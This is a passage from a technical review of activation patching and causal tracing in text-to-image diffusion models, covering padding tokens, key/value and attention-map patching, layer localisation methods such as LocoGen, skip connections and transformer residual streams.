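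Four runs from the same seed can show whether two routes compensate for each other: one with neither route patched, one with each patched alone, and one with both patched. If restoring each encoder alone recovers 10% of the attribute and restoring both recovers 90%, the denoiser needs both. If restoring either alone recovers 80% and restoring both recovers 90%, each can largely replace the other. As with the logic gates, injecting a different prompt into one encoder at a time would miss this redundancy. Spingarn and colleagues avoid this problem by altering every encoder's output and computing the pooled vectors from the altered token vectors.

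### Padding tokens

*Padding Tone* (Toker et al., 2025) examines whether the vectors at the padding positions carry information and, if so, whether they acquire it in the encoder or the denoiser.

To test the encoder, they encoded the prompt with its padding, and also encoded a padding-only sequence. They then replaced either the prompt's padding vectors or its word vectors with vectors from the padding-only sequence. For each model and condition, they generated 5,000 images from 500 prompts and 10 seeds. The table gives the KID, a measure similar to FID, between these images and those from the intact prompt. Lower values mean the images are more similar.

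| Model | Encoder during training on images | Only words kept | Only padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

When the text encoder was frozen, the padding vectors contributed almost nothing to the image. In LDM, an early latent diffusion model whose encoder was trained together with the denoiser, they carried some of the prompt's content. In LLaMA-UNet, which connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net, images generated from the padding vectors alone were closer to the originals than images generated from the word vectors alone.

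The rule may not extend to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a frozen encoder but fills the padding positions with copies of the end token. The end token carries a lot of information. When Toker and colleagues kept only this token in Stable Diffusion 2, the CLIP-Score fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31.

The same replacements were also made in FLUX's denoiser, before each attention block at every step. Images that drew only on the padding vectors then scored 0.22 against the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for padding with no prompt. The padding vectors leave the encoder without useful information, but joint attention later adds some to them. Patching only the encoder's output would have led to the wrong conclusion that FLUX does not use its padding.

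Toker and colleagues suggest that the padding in FLUX holds visual detail more than meaning, because its images resembled the original image (0.72) more than they matched the prompt (0.22). But the two scores have different ranges. Normalised between the no-prompt and full-prompt values, the padding recovers

$$\frac{0.22-0.10}{0.33-0.10} \approx 0.52 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.72-0.46}{1.00-0.46} \approx 0.48$$

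of the match with the prompt and of the similarity to the original image, or about half of each. There is better support for their suggestion in the reverse test. Keeping only the words preserved the full match with the prompt but only 83% of the similarity to the image, so the padding does seem to add details that the prompt doesn't specify.

The padding vectors may also contain information about the image generated in the full-prompt run, which they received through joint attention. The mismatched-seed test could separate the effect of this image information from the effect of the prompt.

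### Language models as encoders

LLaMA-UNet shows why results from CLIP may not apply to large language models used as encoders. Its training adjusted LLaMA through LoRA, a small set of added weights whose strength can be reduced. As Toker and colleagues reduced it, fewer padding tokens carried information, which suggests that the image training taught the encoder to use them. The information was also spread unevenly, with images from the first fifth of the padding having a CLIP-Score of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third. Restoring only the last subject token in such a model would leave out much of the information the denoiser receives.

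A frozen language model may contribute much less. Spingarn and colleagues tested FLUX.2 [klein], whose encoder is Qwen3, along with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [schnell]. They replaced each token's output vector with its average over unrelated sentences in which the same word occupied the same position. The average keeps information about the word and its position but not about the surrounding words. They report that the images were about as good as those from the ordinary embeddings, even for prompts such as "a white box on a black box". In these models, the denoiser apparently determines which colour goes with which box. Patching each of the encoder's layers in turn could therefore miss the mechanism, because it lies outside the encoder.

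Some designs also change what it means to patch a layer. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that a language model's last layer gives suboptimal embeddings, and that averaging the normalised vectors from all layers can work better. With $L$ layers, the denoiser receives

$$c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{norm}(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$. A patch at one layer now reaches the denoiser directly through its own term and indirectly through the later layers. In a model with 32 layers, restoring every token's vector at layer 3 makes 30 of the 32 terms clean, while restoring them at layer 30 makes only three clean. Early layers would therefore look more important even if all layers carried the same information. To measure one layer's direct contribution, the experimenter can replace only its term in the average and leave the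 later layers as they were.

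## Patching keys, values and attention maps

A patch inside the text encoder changes the text embedding that every layer of the denoiser receives. To find out which layer uses a word, the experimenter has to change the embedding at only one layer or a few. Such a patch can replace an attention layer's keys, values, attention map or output.

### What each patch changes

In a small example, a cross-attention layer has one head, two text tokens and two image positions. The recipient prompt contains "red" and "wall", and the donor contains "blue" and "wall". The two runs start from different noise, so the recipient's bicycle is at position 1 and the donor's is at position 2. Queries and keys are single numbers, so $\sqrt{d} = 1$.

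| | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Queries at positions 1 and 2 | 1, −1 | −2, 2 |
| Keys of the colour word and "wall" | 0.7, −0.7 | 0.35, −0.35 |
| Value of the colour word | 10 units of red | 10 units of blue |
| Value of "wall" | 10 units of brick | 10 units of brick |

At position 1 of the recipient run, the score is $1 \times 0.7 = 0.7$ for "red" and $1 \times (-0.7) = -0.7$ for "wall". The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, so the position receives 8 units of red and 2 of brick. The same arithmetic gives the result of each patch:

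| Copied from the donor | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 red, 2 brick | 2 red, 8 brick |
| Keys | 6.7 red, 3.3 brick | 3.3 red, 6.7 brick |
| Values | 8 blue, 2 brick | 2 blue, 8 brick |
| Keys and values | 6.7 blue, 3.3 brick | 3.3 blue, 6.7 brick |
| Attention map | 2 red, 8 brick | 8 red, 2 brick |
| Output | 2 blue, 8 brick | 8 blue, 2 brick |

Keys determine which parts of the image attend to each word. Patching in the donor's keys makes some of the colour leak from the bicycle onto the wall, but the colour stays red. Values determine what information those parts receive, so the donor's values turn the bicycle blue without moving it. The donor's attention map moves the colour to where the donor's bicycle was, but the colour stays red because the values still come from the recipient. Copying the layer's output replaces everything the layer adds to the image, so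 it also brings in the donor's layout.

"Red" and "blue" both describe the bicycle and may have similar keys. If so, they differ mostly in their values, and patching the keys may have little effect on colour, even in a layer that supplies it. When patching attention maps or outputs, experimenters must also choose between stored and recomputed donor activations, a choice that doesn't arise for a U-Net's keys and values.

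### Replacing the map

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) introduced map replacement as an image-editing method in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. To turn a red bicycle blue, a user generates the red bicycle and saves its cross-attention maps. The user then runs the model from the same noise with a prompt for a blue bicycle, replacing the new maps with the saved ones. The saved maps determine the placement while the values come from the new prompt, so ideally the same bicycle appears in blue.

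In this design the red run is the donor and the blue run is the recipient. With the numbers above, position 1 receives 8 units of blue and 2 of brick, as it does when the blue values go into the red run. The two patches give the same result for a single layer and a single latent. Over a whole run they differ, because the saved maps were computed from the red run's latents, whereas a layer with patched values recomputes its map from the current latent.

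A saved attention map has one column for each token, so it fits a new prompt only if the tokens line up. When the new prompt has extra words, Prompt-to-Prompt copies the columns of the shared words and keeps the new run's columns for the rest. The weights at a position could then add up to more than 1. For example, copied weights of 0.8 and 0.2 plus a weight of 0.3 for an added word make 1.3, and the layer's output may grow unless the experimenter rescales them. Prompt-to-Prompt can also multiply one word's column by a constant to strengthen or weaken that word.

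The success of such edits is evidence that attention maps control layout. It doesn't show which layers matter, because the method replaces maps throughout the network.

### A second prompt in a window of layers

LocoGen, the method introduced in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, searches for the cross-attention layers that control a visual attribute, such as the style of Van Gogh. It gives some of these layers a different prompt, which replaces their keys and values together.

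1. Choose a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers, starting with $m = 1$ at the first layer.
2. Give the layers in the window the embeddings of "A house in the style of painting" and all other layers those of "A house in the style of Van Gogh". Do the same with the other prompts in the set.
3. Generate the images and average their CLIP-Scores against the original prompts.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat, until it has covered all $M$ layers. There are $M - m + 1$ positions. (The printed pseudocode stops one position early.)
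5. If no position lowers the average score past a threshold, increase $m$ by one and start again.

For facts, the best window is the one whose images score highest against the updated prompt.

Using only adjacent layers leaves far fewer combinations to test. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 68 windows of three adjacent layers but 54,740 ways to choose any three. The restriction is a drawback when two distant layers can each supply the style on its own. Patching only one of them leaves the style in place, so the smallest window that works must span both, including any layers between them that may contribute nothing.

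The search found these windows:

| Model and number of layers | First layer of the window | $m$ in the main text | $m$ in the caption to the score plots | $m$ in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (16) | objects and facts 6, style 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (16) | facts 7, objects and style 8 | 2 for style | 3 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (70) | objects 15, style and facts 45 | 3 for style and facts, 5 for objects | 3 for style, 5 for facts | 5 |
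| DeepFloyd IF (22) | depends on the prompt | 3 | not given | 3 |

The window sizes conflict for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, although the starting layers agree. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore test every size from 2 to 5. The appendix also describes a shorter search than the algorithm does. The researchers first chose two layers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the CLIP-Score for style levelled off after $m = 2$. For the other models, they tested only window sizes near the same proportion of layers, so those windows may not be the smallest that work.

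If Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention layers are numbered from 1, layer 6 is the last in the down blocks, layer 7 is the only one in the mid block, and layers 8 and 9 are the first two in the up blocks. Both windows are therefore close to the point where the U-Net's spatial resolution is lowest.

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, has the same windows as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The paper cites this as evidence that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from trained weights and may have left the windows where they were. Two models with the same architecture, trained separately from scratch, would make a better test. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 come close, and their windows for objects and facts differ, but so do their text encoders.

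#### Prompt-dependent layers in DeepFloyd

In DeepFloyd IF, the window depends on the prompt, even among prompts of the same kind. The British monarch changes when the window starts at layer 6, and the President of the United States changes when it starts at layer 12. Van Gogh's style also changes at layer 12, but Monet's changes at layer 16.

Averaging over prompts could hide such a pattern. If patching had its effect at layer 6 for half the prompts and at layer 12 for the other half, the average curve would have two shallow dips, and a researcher might conclude that only a wide window works. Plotting a curve for each prompt before averaging would show the difference.

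#### How strong the effect is

Five people checked the windows for the four models other than DeepFloyd. They compared 132 pairs of original and altered images and rated the change in the attribute from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The paper reports a verification rate of 92.58%, which counts every rating above 1. Stricter cut-offs give a more varied picture:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 4 or more | Rated 5 |
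|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.7% | 59.2% |

Patching the chosen layers had a strong effect on which person appeared, but usually only weakened an artist's style. The raters saw no images from windows elsewhere in the network, so the study can't show how much better the chosen windows are than others.

Another experiment, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, patched only part of a key or value vector. The researchers compared prompts with and without an artist's name and ranked the 1,280 numbers in these vectors by how much they differed between the two sets. Setting the top 50 or 100 to zero in the chosen layers weakened the style. Zeroing more weakened it further but also damaged the images, possibly because the same numbers carry other attributes. Zeroing 100 randomly chosen numbers would show how much of the effect comes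 from damage alone.

### Rendered text and joint attention

Staniszewski and colleagues looked for the layers that determine the lettering on signs. For each layer in turn, they ran a source prompt and overwrote that layer's text keys and values with those saved from a target prompt, which asked for a different word. They checked the lettering with an OCR program.

In Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF, giving one layer the target prompt's embeddings, as LocoGen does, has the same effect without a saved run. This doesn't work with the joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3, where the tenth block, for example, was trained on text vectors that nine earlier blocks had updated, not on raw embeddings. The altered text vectors would also pass into later blocks, so the patch would not be confined to one layer.

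Saving keys and values from a full run of the target prompt avoids the first problem, since they come from text that has had all nine updates, but it only reduces the second. Under joint attention, the text tokens also attend to the patched keys and values, so the source prompt's text vectors pick up some information about the new word and carry it into later blocks. Part of the effect of patching a single block in Stable Diffusion 3 may therefore come from the blocks after it. In a U-Net with ordinary cross-attention, the text vectors don't carry information forward this way.

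#### One layer or three

Patching changed the lettering most at layers 55, 56 and 57 of 70 in Stable Diffusion XL, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd IF, and layer 10 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These attention layers hold 0.61%, 0.21% and 0.23% of the models' parameters, respectively. In Stable Diffusion XL, they don't overlap with LocoGen's windows for objects, style or facts.

Normalised in the same way as before, the letter-overlap scores of Staniszewski and colleagues show how much of the old word each patch removed, as well as how much of the new word it wrote:

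| Model | Patched layers | Share of the old word lost | Share of the new word gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 55–57 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

In Stable Diffusion 3, the old word's score fell from 0.544 to 0.266, while an unrelated word scored 0.231, so the old word lost $0.278/0.313 \approx 0.89$ of its margin over the unrelated word. Patching these layers nearly erases the old word in all three models. But patching layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 isn't enough to write the new word reliably, at least on these prompts. Either other layers also contribute to the spelling, or the mismatch between the saved text and the current image garbles the letters.

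The researchers also varied the number of patched layers in Stable Diffusion XL:

| Patched layers | Match with the old word | Match with the new word | SSIM with the unpatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55–57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 54–63 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 30 layers, up to layer 63 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
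| All 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Patching three layers works nearly as well as patching all 70 and preserves far more of the picture. Adding layer 56 produces most of the gain. Patching layer 55 alone weakens the old word but hardly produces the new one. The table doesn't include layer 56 alone, so it doesn't show whether patching that layer would work as well without layer 55.

Fine-tuning provides separate evidence for the role of these three layers. To improve the text that Stable Diffusion XL renders in images, the researchers used LoRA to train different sets of three neighbouring layers, including the sets with the highest and lowest total patching scores. Training layers 55 to 57 improved the lettering much more than training any other set, and training some of the others made it worse than in the original model. By contrast, Hase and colleagues found that patching scores in language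 models poorly predicted where an edit would work.

#### Keys without values

Both LocoGen and the lettering experiment replace keys and values together, so neither shows which of the two carries the attribute. A comparison with Prompt-to-Prompt offers a hint. Staniszewski and colleagues adapted that method to Stable Diffusion 3 in two ways, one of which overwrote only the text part of the keys. On simple signs, the results were:

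| Method | Match with the new word | SSIM with the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Text keys and values at layer 10 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt, text keys only | 0.90 | 0.58 |

When only the keys were overwritten, the new word came out well, but the rest of the picture changed considerably. This fits the worked example, in which the map also depends on the queries. The queries come from the new image, so the old keys alone can't preserve the old layout. The ordinary version kept more of the picture but often failed to change the word. The paper describes its method as consistently better than Prompt-to-Prompt on both counts, but Prompt-to-Prompt has the better SSIM here.

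To separate the effects of keys and values, an experimenter could run LocoGen's search twice with the same prompts and seeds, replacing only the keys the first time and only the values the second. The values would probably matter more for a colour swap, but the keys might matter more for "above" and "below", since these words affect where objects appear.

### Single attention heads

An attention layer's output is the sum of contributions from several heads, each with its own attention map, so patching the whole layer can't show which head is responsible for an effect. Wang and colleagues studied individual heads in their small two-shape models, the largest of which had 12 layers with 12 heads each. In one version, each word was represented by a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence, so the denoiser had to do any combining of words itself.

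They recorded over ten million attention maps. To make these manageable, they grouped image positions by object and text tokens by type, then averaged the attention between each pair of groups. The averages pointed to two heads. Head 8 of layer 2 linked the first object's position to relation words such as "above", and head 3 of layer 4 linked each object to the word for its shape.

The relation head's query contains the image position's coordinates, and its key contains the relation word. For "above", their product increases smoothly toward the top of the canvas. The head's output then tags the positions where the first object should go, and the shape head attends from those positions to the shape word.

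These are the two heads from the ablation results mentioned earlier. Ablating the relation head reduced correct arrangements from 67% to 33%, and ablating the shape head reduced correct shapes from 90% to 76%. Other heads had little effect in either test. The remaining 33% is still well above the one in eight expected from choosing among eight relations at random, so some information about the relation reaches the image by another route, perhaps through the several heads that link the second object to the relation words.

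Ablation alone can't show that one head passes its result to the other. To test this, Wang and colleagues added the relation head's output to the codes for image position and gave the sum to the shape head in place of the image. The shape head then attended to "square" from the tagged positions. Without the relation head's output, no clear pattern appeared. This shows that the shape head can use the tag, but the result was an attention pattern, not a finished image. A fuller test would copy the relation head's output from a run with "below" into a run with "above" and check whether the shapes swap places.

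#### A different circuit with T5

A model with T5 as its text encoder can reach similar accuracy through a different circuit. The researchers masked text tokens one at a time and found that hiding the relation word had little effect. Hiding the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%. Hiding the second lowered it by 50% and also reduced the scores for shapes and for matching colours to shapes. T5 had already encoded the relation in the embeddings of the shape words, and the denoiser read it from those embeddings.

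They confirmed this by changing the vector for the second shape word. From many prompts, they estimated which part of the vector represented each spatial relation. They then subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". In the examples shown, the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. Because the added part was tripled, the result shows that the model responds to it, but not that the natural amount would be enough to move the objects.

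The choice of encoder affects which single tokens are worth patching. Replacing the key and value of "above" with those of "below" should affect the image in the model with random word vectors, but may do almost nothing in the T5 model. An experimenter who patched only that token in the T5 model might wrongly conclude that the layer ignores spatial relations.

The T5 circuit also reacts to words that should make no difference. When Wang and colleagues added "the" before the second object, the largest models changed as follows:

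| Text encoder | Correct relation, usual prompt | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

In the T5 model, the extra word shifted the second shape word's vector in a direction that the denoiser processed as a relation, so the pictures tended towards particular arrangements. Two prompts that differ only by "the" could therefore produce a patching effect that looks spatial. Running such a pair as a control would measure that effect.

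The CLIP model also drew the relation mainly from the shape words, although it was robust to the extra "the". Removing two of its heads together reduced relation accuracy to near chance but also somewhat affected shapes and colours, so the relation was less cleanly separated from them than in the model with random word vectors.

These models drew squares, circles and triangles in two colours, and the evidence from a full-sized model is more limited. PixArt-Sigma, a pre-trained diffusion transformer, had nontrivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. For "A dog is on the left of a human", masking suggested that the relation was encoded mostly in the relation word but also in the nouns. A search of the model's weights identified three attention heads that may handle spatial relations, but this search is the only evidence of their importance, because the researchers did not test the effect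 of removing them.

### Ranking blocks without patching

Testing every window or head takes many images. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, instead rank blocks by attention contribution, which they compute during ordinary runs. For text token $j$ and image position $i$ in one block, the contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O \Big\rVert$$

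Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value, and $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix. The formula measures the length of the vector that the token adds to the image position. The researchers average this length over all positions, prompts and seeds, and select the $K$ blocks with the highest averages for the words of interest, such as "Albert Einstein".

This score is more informative than an attention map alone, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value is small. But it measures only the size of the contribution, not its content. In the worked example, with an output matrix of 1, "red" contributes 8 at position 1 and 2 at position 2, for an average of 5. "Blue" would also score 5, and so would "red" with the donor's map, which puts the colour in the wrong place. The score also doesn't show whether later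 blocks use the vector or cancel it.

Zarei and colleagues therefore checked their rankings by patching. They gave the selected blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert", and measured whether the subject disappeared. Their prompts covered 1,108 artists, as well as celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. They tested PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks).

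The number of blocks needed varied widely. In PixArt-α, replacing the text in four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12. In FLUX, replacing it in two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP-Score of copyrighted characters, while information about animals was spread across more blocks. The same window size can therefore be too large for one artist's style and too small for another's.

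They also compared the ranking with a direct search on PixArt-α. The search covered all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first.

| Method | Drop in CLIP-Score | Drop in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 28 windows | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Six blocks with the highest contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

The ranking achieved 84% and 86% of the search's effect with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. However, the six ranked blocks could be anywhere in the network, while the search only tested windows of six neighbouring blocks, so a perfect ranking would have done at least as well as the best window. The comparison also lacks a baseline of six random blocks. Giving more blocks a neutral prompt will usually weaken the subject whichever blocks they are, so this baseline matters for judging how much of the effect comes from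 the ranking.

The check is harder to interpret in FLUX, where the researchers ran the model on both prompts and overwrote the whole text input of the selected blocks, not just the keys and values. If a selected block then passes its neutral text on to the next block, the name is missing from later blocks too, even those outside the selection. This alone would make early blocks look more important. Restoring the original text vectors after each patched block would avoid the problem, as would overwriting only the text keys and values used in the image's attention and leaving the text's own attention unchanged.

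The ranking also can't determine how many blocks, $K$, to choose. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right $K$ still requires patching and scoring images, and that no benchmark with known locations exists. The small models of Wang and colleagues could provide a partial one, since removing heads has shown which heads matter. If attention contribution is reliable, it should rank layer 2 highly for "above" in the model with random word vectors, and rank the second shape word higher than the relation word in the T5 model.

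## Patching the layers that carry the image

Only 16 of the 70 layers that Basu and colleagues traced in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are cross-attention layers. The rest are 16 self-attention layers, 16 feed-forward layers and 22 residual convolutional blocks, none of which takes the text embeddings as input. Information about the prompt reaches them only as part of the image features, so copying one of their activations also copies part of a picture.

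### Restoring one layer out of 70

When Basu and colleagues restored the layers one at a time at every denoising step, layers throughout the U-Net could bring an attribute back, and different attributes depended on different layers. Their example pictures include these:

| Attribute | A layer that restored it | A layer that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | second residual block of the second down block | first cross-attention layer |
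| Style | first self-attention layer | last cross-attention layer of the third down block |
| Colour | first feed-forward layer of the second down block | mid-block feed-forward layer |
| Action | mid-block cross-attention layer | last cross-attention layer of the third down block |

The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colour or action, and the mid-block cross-attention layer restored only action. Basu and colleagues conclude that knowledge in the U-Net is distributed, unlike factual knowledge in language models. They also call cross-attention layers causally unimportant, although the mid-block layer is an exception.

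The paper reports that causal layers are densest in the up blocks, but it doesn't give the proportion of causal layers in each part of the network. The up blocks contain 39 of the 70 layers, compared with 26 in the down blocks and 5 in the mid block, so they would contain the most causal layers even if position made no difference.

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* repeated the tracing on other models. Causal layers were again widespread in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only about 5% of layers were causal in Stable Diffusion XL, and DeepFloyd IF had no strong causal layers.

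Depth may explain part of the result for Stable Diffusion XL. It has 70 cross-attention layers, each paired with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which makes at least 210 layers, three times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4. A single restored layer therefore has more corrupted layers to outweigh. Depth doesn't explain the result for DeepFloyd, which has only 22 cross-attention layers.

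### A style layer that comes before the text

The style result has a problem that follows from the order of the layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, self-attention runs before cross-attention in each transformer block, so the first self-attention layer runs before any text has entered the denoiser. Its activation depends only on the latent and the step:

$$h_1 = h_1(z_t, t)$$

If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, this activation is identical in both at the first step, so copying it changes nothing. From the second step onwards, the activations differ only because the latents do, so the patch brings in the clean run's half-formed painting. Basu and colleagues conclude that this layer stores knowledge about style, but their experiment can't show that, because the layer never receives the artist's name.

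If the donor activations were recomputed, the patch would replace each activation with itself, and the picture would be the same as in the corrupted run. The style returns in some pictures, so the donor activations must have been stored, which the paper does not mention.

Layers after the first cross-attention layer can contain both prompt information and the donor's picture. This may also explain the appendix experiment described earlier, in which restoring a residual block brought an object back even though the later cross-attention layers received only noise. The stored activation may already have contained the object's outline from the clean run.

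### When full restoration localises nothing

One of the code tests described earlier copies the denoiser's final output at every step from a donor run to a recipient run that starts from the same noise. The recipient run then reproduces the donor's image, whatever its own prompt. As a restoration, this patch would score a perfect 1, but that score doesn't show where the model processes "Van Gogh".

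Recomputing the donor doesn't avoid this, because replacing the final output with the clean prompt's output on the current latent is the same as generating the picture from the clean prompt.

Layers near the output come close to this limiting case. Only a normalisation and a convolution follow the last up block, so copying that block's whole output determines the noise prediction. Restoration scores may therefore rise towards the end of the network even if the later layers have no special role. This is another possible reason why causal layers are concentrated in the up blocks.

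Starting the two runs from different noise reveals how little the final output carries by itself. Let $z^D_t$ be the donor's latents and $z'_t$ those of a recipient that receives the donor's stored noise predictions. The predictions cancel in the difference between the runs, which leaves

$$z'_{t-1} - z^D_{t-1} = a_t\,(z'_t - z^D_t)$$

Since $a_t = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t}$, the product over all steps simplifies to

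$$z'_0 - z^D_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_T}}\;(z'_T - z^D_T)$$

With $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_T = 0.005$, the original difference in noise grows about 14-fold and obscures the donor's picture, so the component that scores perfectly with matched seeds fails completely in the mismatched-seed test.

### What image editing shows about these features

Image-editing methods provide evidence of how much of a picture the features contain. In *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) set out to change what a picture shows while keeping its layout, for example by turning a horse into a robot horse in the same pose. For a real photograph, they run DDIM backwards to find the noise from which Stable Diffusion reconstructs it. They then run the model from that noise with an empty prompt and copy features from the up blocks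 into a second run from the same noise with the new prompt.

Because the donor prompt is empty, the copied features contain no description of the horse in words. Everything they transfer comes from the picture. The shared noise may also preserve some of the layout, but it can't explain the differences between the following versions, which all use it:

| Copied from the donor | Result |
|---|---|
| Features at one intermediate layer (layer 4) | structure only partly preserved |
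| Features at layers 4 to 11 | structure preserved, but the donor's colours leak into the new picture |
| Self-attention maps only | misaligned structure |
| Features at layer 4 and self-attention maps | structure preserved with little leakage |

In one example with features from layers 4 to 11, shades of the original figure's red T-shirt and blue jeans appeared in the new picture. Similarly, if restoring a late layer in a colour experiment makes a car red again, the patch may have copied red areas from the clean picture rather than the meaning of "red".

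The self-attention maps failed on their own because they record only how strongly positions attend to one another. The features supply what those positions show. Tumanyan and colleagues compared features from 20 pictures of human-like figures halfway through generation. Features at layer 4 marked legs, torsos and heads in much the same way across very different pictures. Features at later layers contained progressively finer detail, which eventually became the predicted noise. This fits the idea that scores approach the limiting case in layers nearer the output.

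### Skip connections around a patched layer

A patch can also have too little effect, because a U-Net offers other routes from the latent to the output. In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, twelve skip connections run from the down blocks to the up blocks. At each stage $i$, the up block joins the main activation $u_{i-1}$ to a skip activation $s_i$ before processing both:

$$u_i = f_i\big([u_{i-1},\, s_i],\, c,\, t\big)$$

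If an experimenter replaces the activation at the bottleneck, where the resolution is lowest, all twelve skip activations still come from the recipient.

Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, tested these routes in Stable Diffusion 2. They ran two prompts from the same noise and copied activations from one run into the other. In their example, the donor image shows an elephant and the recipient image shows a zebra.

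| Copied activations | Effect on the zebra picture |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | almost none |
| Three skips nearest the bottleneck | little |
| Next three skips | the elephant's outline and savannah, with the zebra's stripes and colour scheme |
| Next three skips | random distortions |
| Three outermost skips | resembles a pixel-by-pixel blend |

In the group that transferred the elephant's outline, two skips had most of the effect. The first transferred only the structure of the foreground, and the second hardly changed the picture by itself, but together they determined the whole layout. Testing skips one at a time would have made the second look unimportant.

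The weak effect at the bottleneck shows that other routes can preserve the recipient's picture, but the bottleneck may still be active. The weak effect may also be specific to this kind of model. Schaerf and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on models trained on narrow datasets such as faces, in which replacing the bottleneck activation changed high-level content but kept the structure and background.

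*FreeU* (2023) reports that skip connections mainly carry high-frequency information, meaning fine detail and edges. This is consistent with their role in layout, because edges also show where objects are. The experiments also differ, since *FreeU* multiplies the main and skip features from a single run by constants, while patching replaces the skip features with those from another run.

The effect of a patch therefore depends on its position in the U-Net. A patch in an early down block can spread through the main path and most of the skips. A patch in the mid block affects none of the skips, and one in an up block combines with skip activations from the recipient. Differences in patching effects between layers partly reflect how far each patch can spread.

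### The residual stream of a transformer

Diffusion transformers of the original design have no such long-range skips, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Skip-Tuning in Diffusion Sampling* (2024) notes. They have a residual stream, an array that every block reads and adds to. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the image stream of FLUX.1 as

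$$H^{\ell+1} = H^{\ell} + B_\ell(H^{\ell}, c)$$

where $H^\ell$ is the stream entering block $\ell$ and $B_\ell$ is what the block adds. An experimenter can copy either the whole stream $H^{\ell+1}$ or only the update $B_\ell$.

Copying the whole stream extends the limiting case to every depth. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how FLUX's pooled text vector adjusts normalisation and gating inside the blocks. Suppose the experimenter uses the donor's pooled vector and copies both the image and text streams after some block. At the same step, the remaining blocks would receive exactly what they received in the donor run and predict the same velocity, so every block would get a perfect score.

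Copying only the image stream is more informative, because later blocks can still read the recipient's text. If a patch after block 10 keeps the recipient's colour but one after block 30 produces the donor's, the blocks between them contribute to the colour. This comparison still doesn't isolate one layer. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) points out that text and image share attention throughout FLUX.2, so there is no single layer where they meet.

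Copying a block's update isolates that block's contribution. Butt and colleagues set the image update to zero in the last of FLUX.1's 19 double-stream blocks, which they number 18. The pictures no longer followed the prompt for curly hair, facial expression or season, and the 38 later blocks didn't restore these attributes. The researchers conclude that this block adds these attributes to the image stream.

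The result shows that the later blocks depend on this update, even though they still receive the text. But removing an entire update may disrupt those blocks in ways unrelated to hair or seasons, and the paper shows no pictures with other blocks removed for comparison. Copying the same update from a run with "straight" hair into one with "coily" hair would be a better test, because the block would still contribute a plausible update.

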